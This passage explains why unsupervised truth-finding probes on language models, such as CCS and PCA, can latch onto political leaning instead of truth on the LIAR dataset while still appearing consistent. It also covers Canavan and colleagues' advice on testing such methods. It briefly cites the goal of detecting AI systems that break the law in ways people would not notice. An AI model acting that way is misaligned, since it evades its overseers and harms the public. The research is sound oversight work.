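Suppose a researcher uses these methods to find out which of a thousand political statements are accurate, but the methods sort the statements by political leaning instead, as on LIAR. The CCS loss could still be low, because political leaning can be as consistent as truth. It could also be low on new statements, since the probe has found a real feature of the text rather than a quirk of the training set. Rerunning the method from another starting point could give the same result. If she tried several methods, most would agree with one another. The PCA combinations would disagree, and she might discard them as unreliable, although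 they were the only ones that came closer to the facts on LIAR.

She could check a sample of the statements herself, and on LIAR this would reveal the problem. But the method is most useful where she can't do this. Canavan and colleagues give the example of detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. A method that had found the wrong feature might appear to work until it missed something disastrous.

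Canavan and colleagues recommend testing new methods on datasets that contain the difficulties researchers expect in real use. This is better than relying on ordinary benchmarks, where even random labels in a prompt can seem to work well. But a test on questions with known answers is useful only if the questions with unknown answers are difficult in the same way. They warn that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail in use because of a difficulty nobody foresaw.
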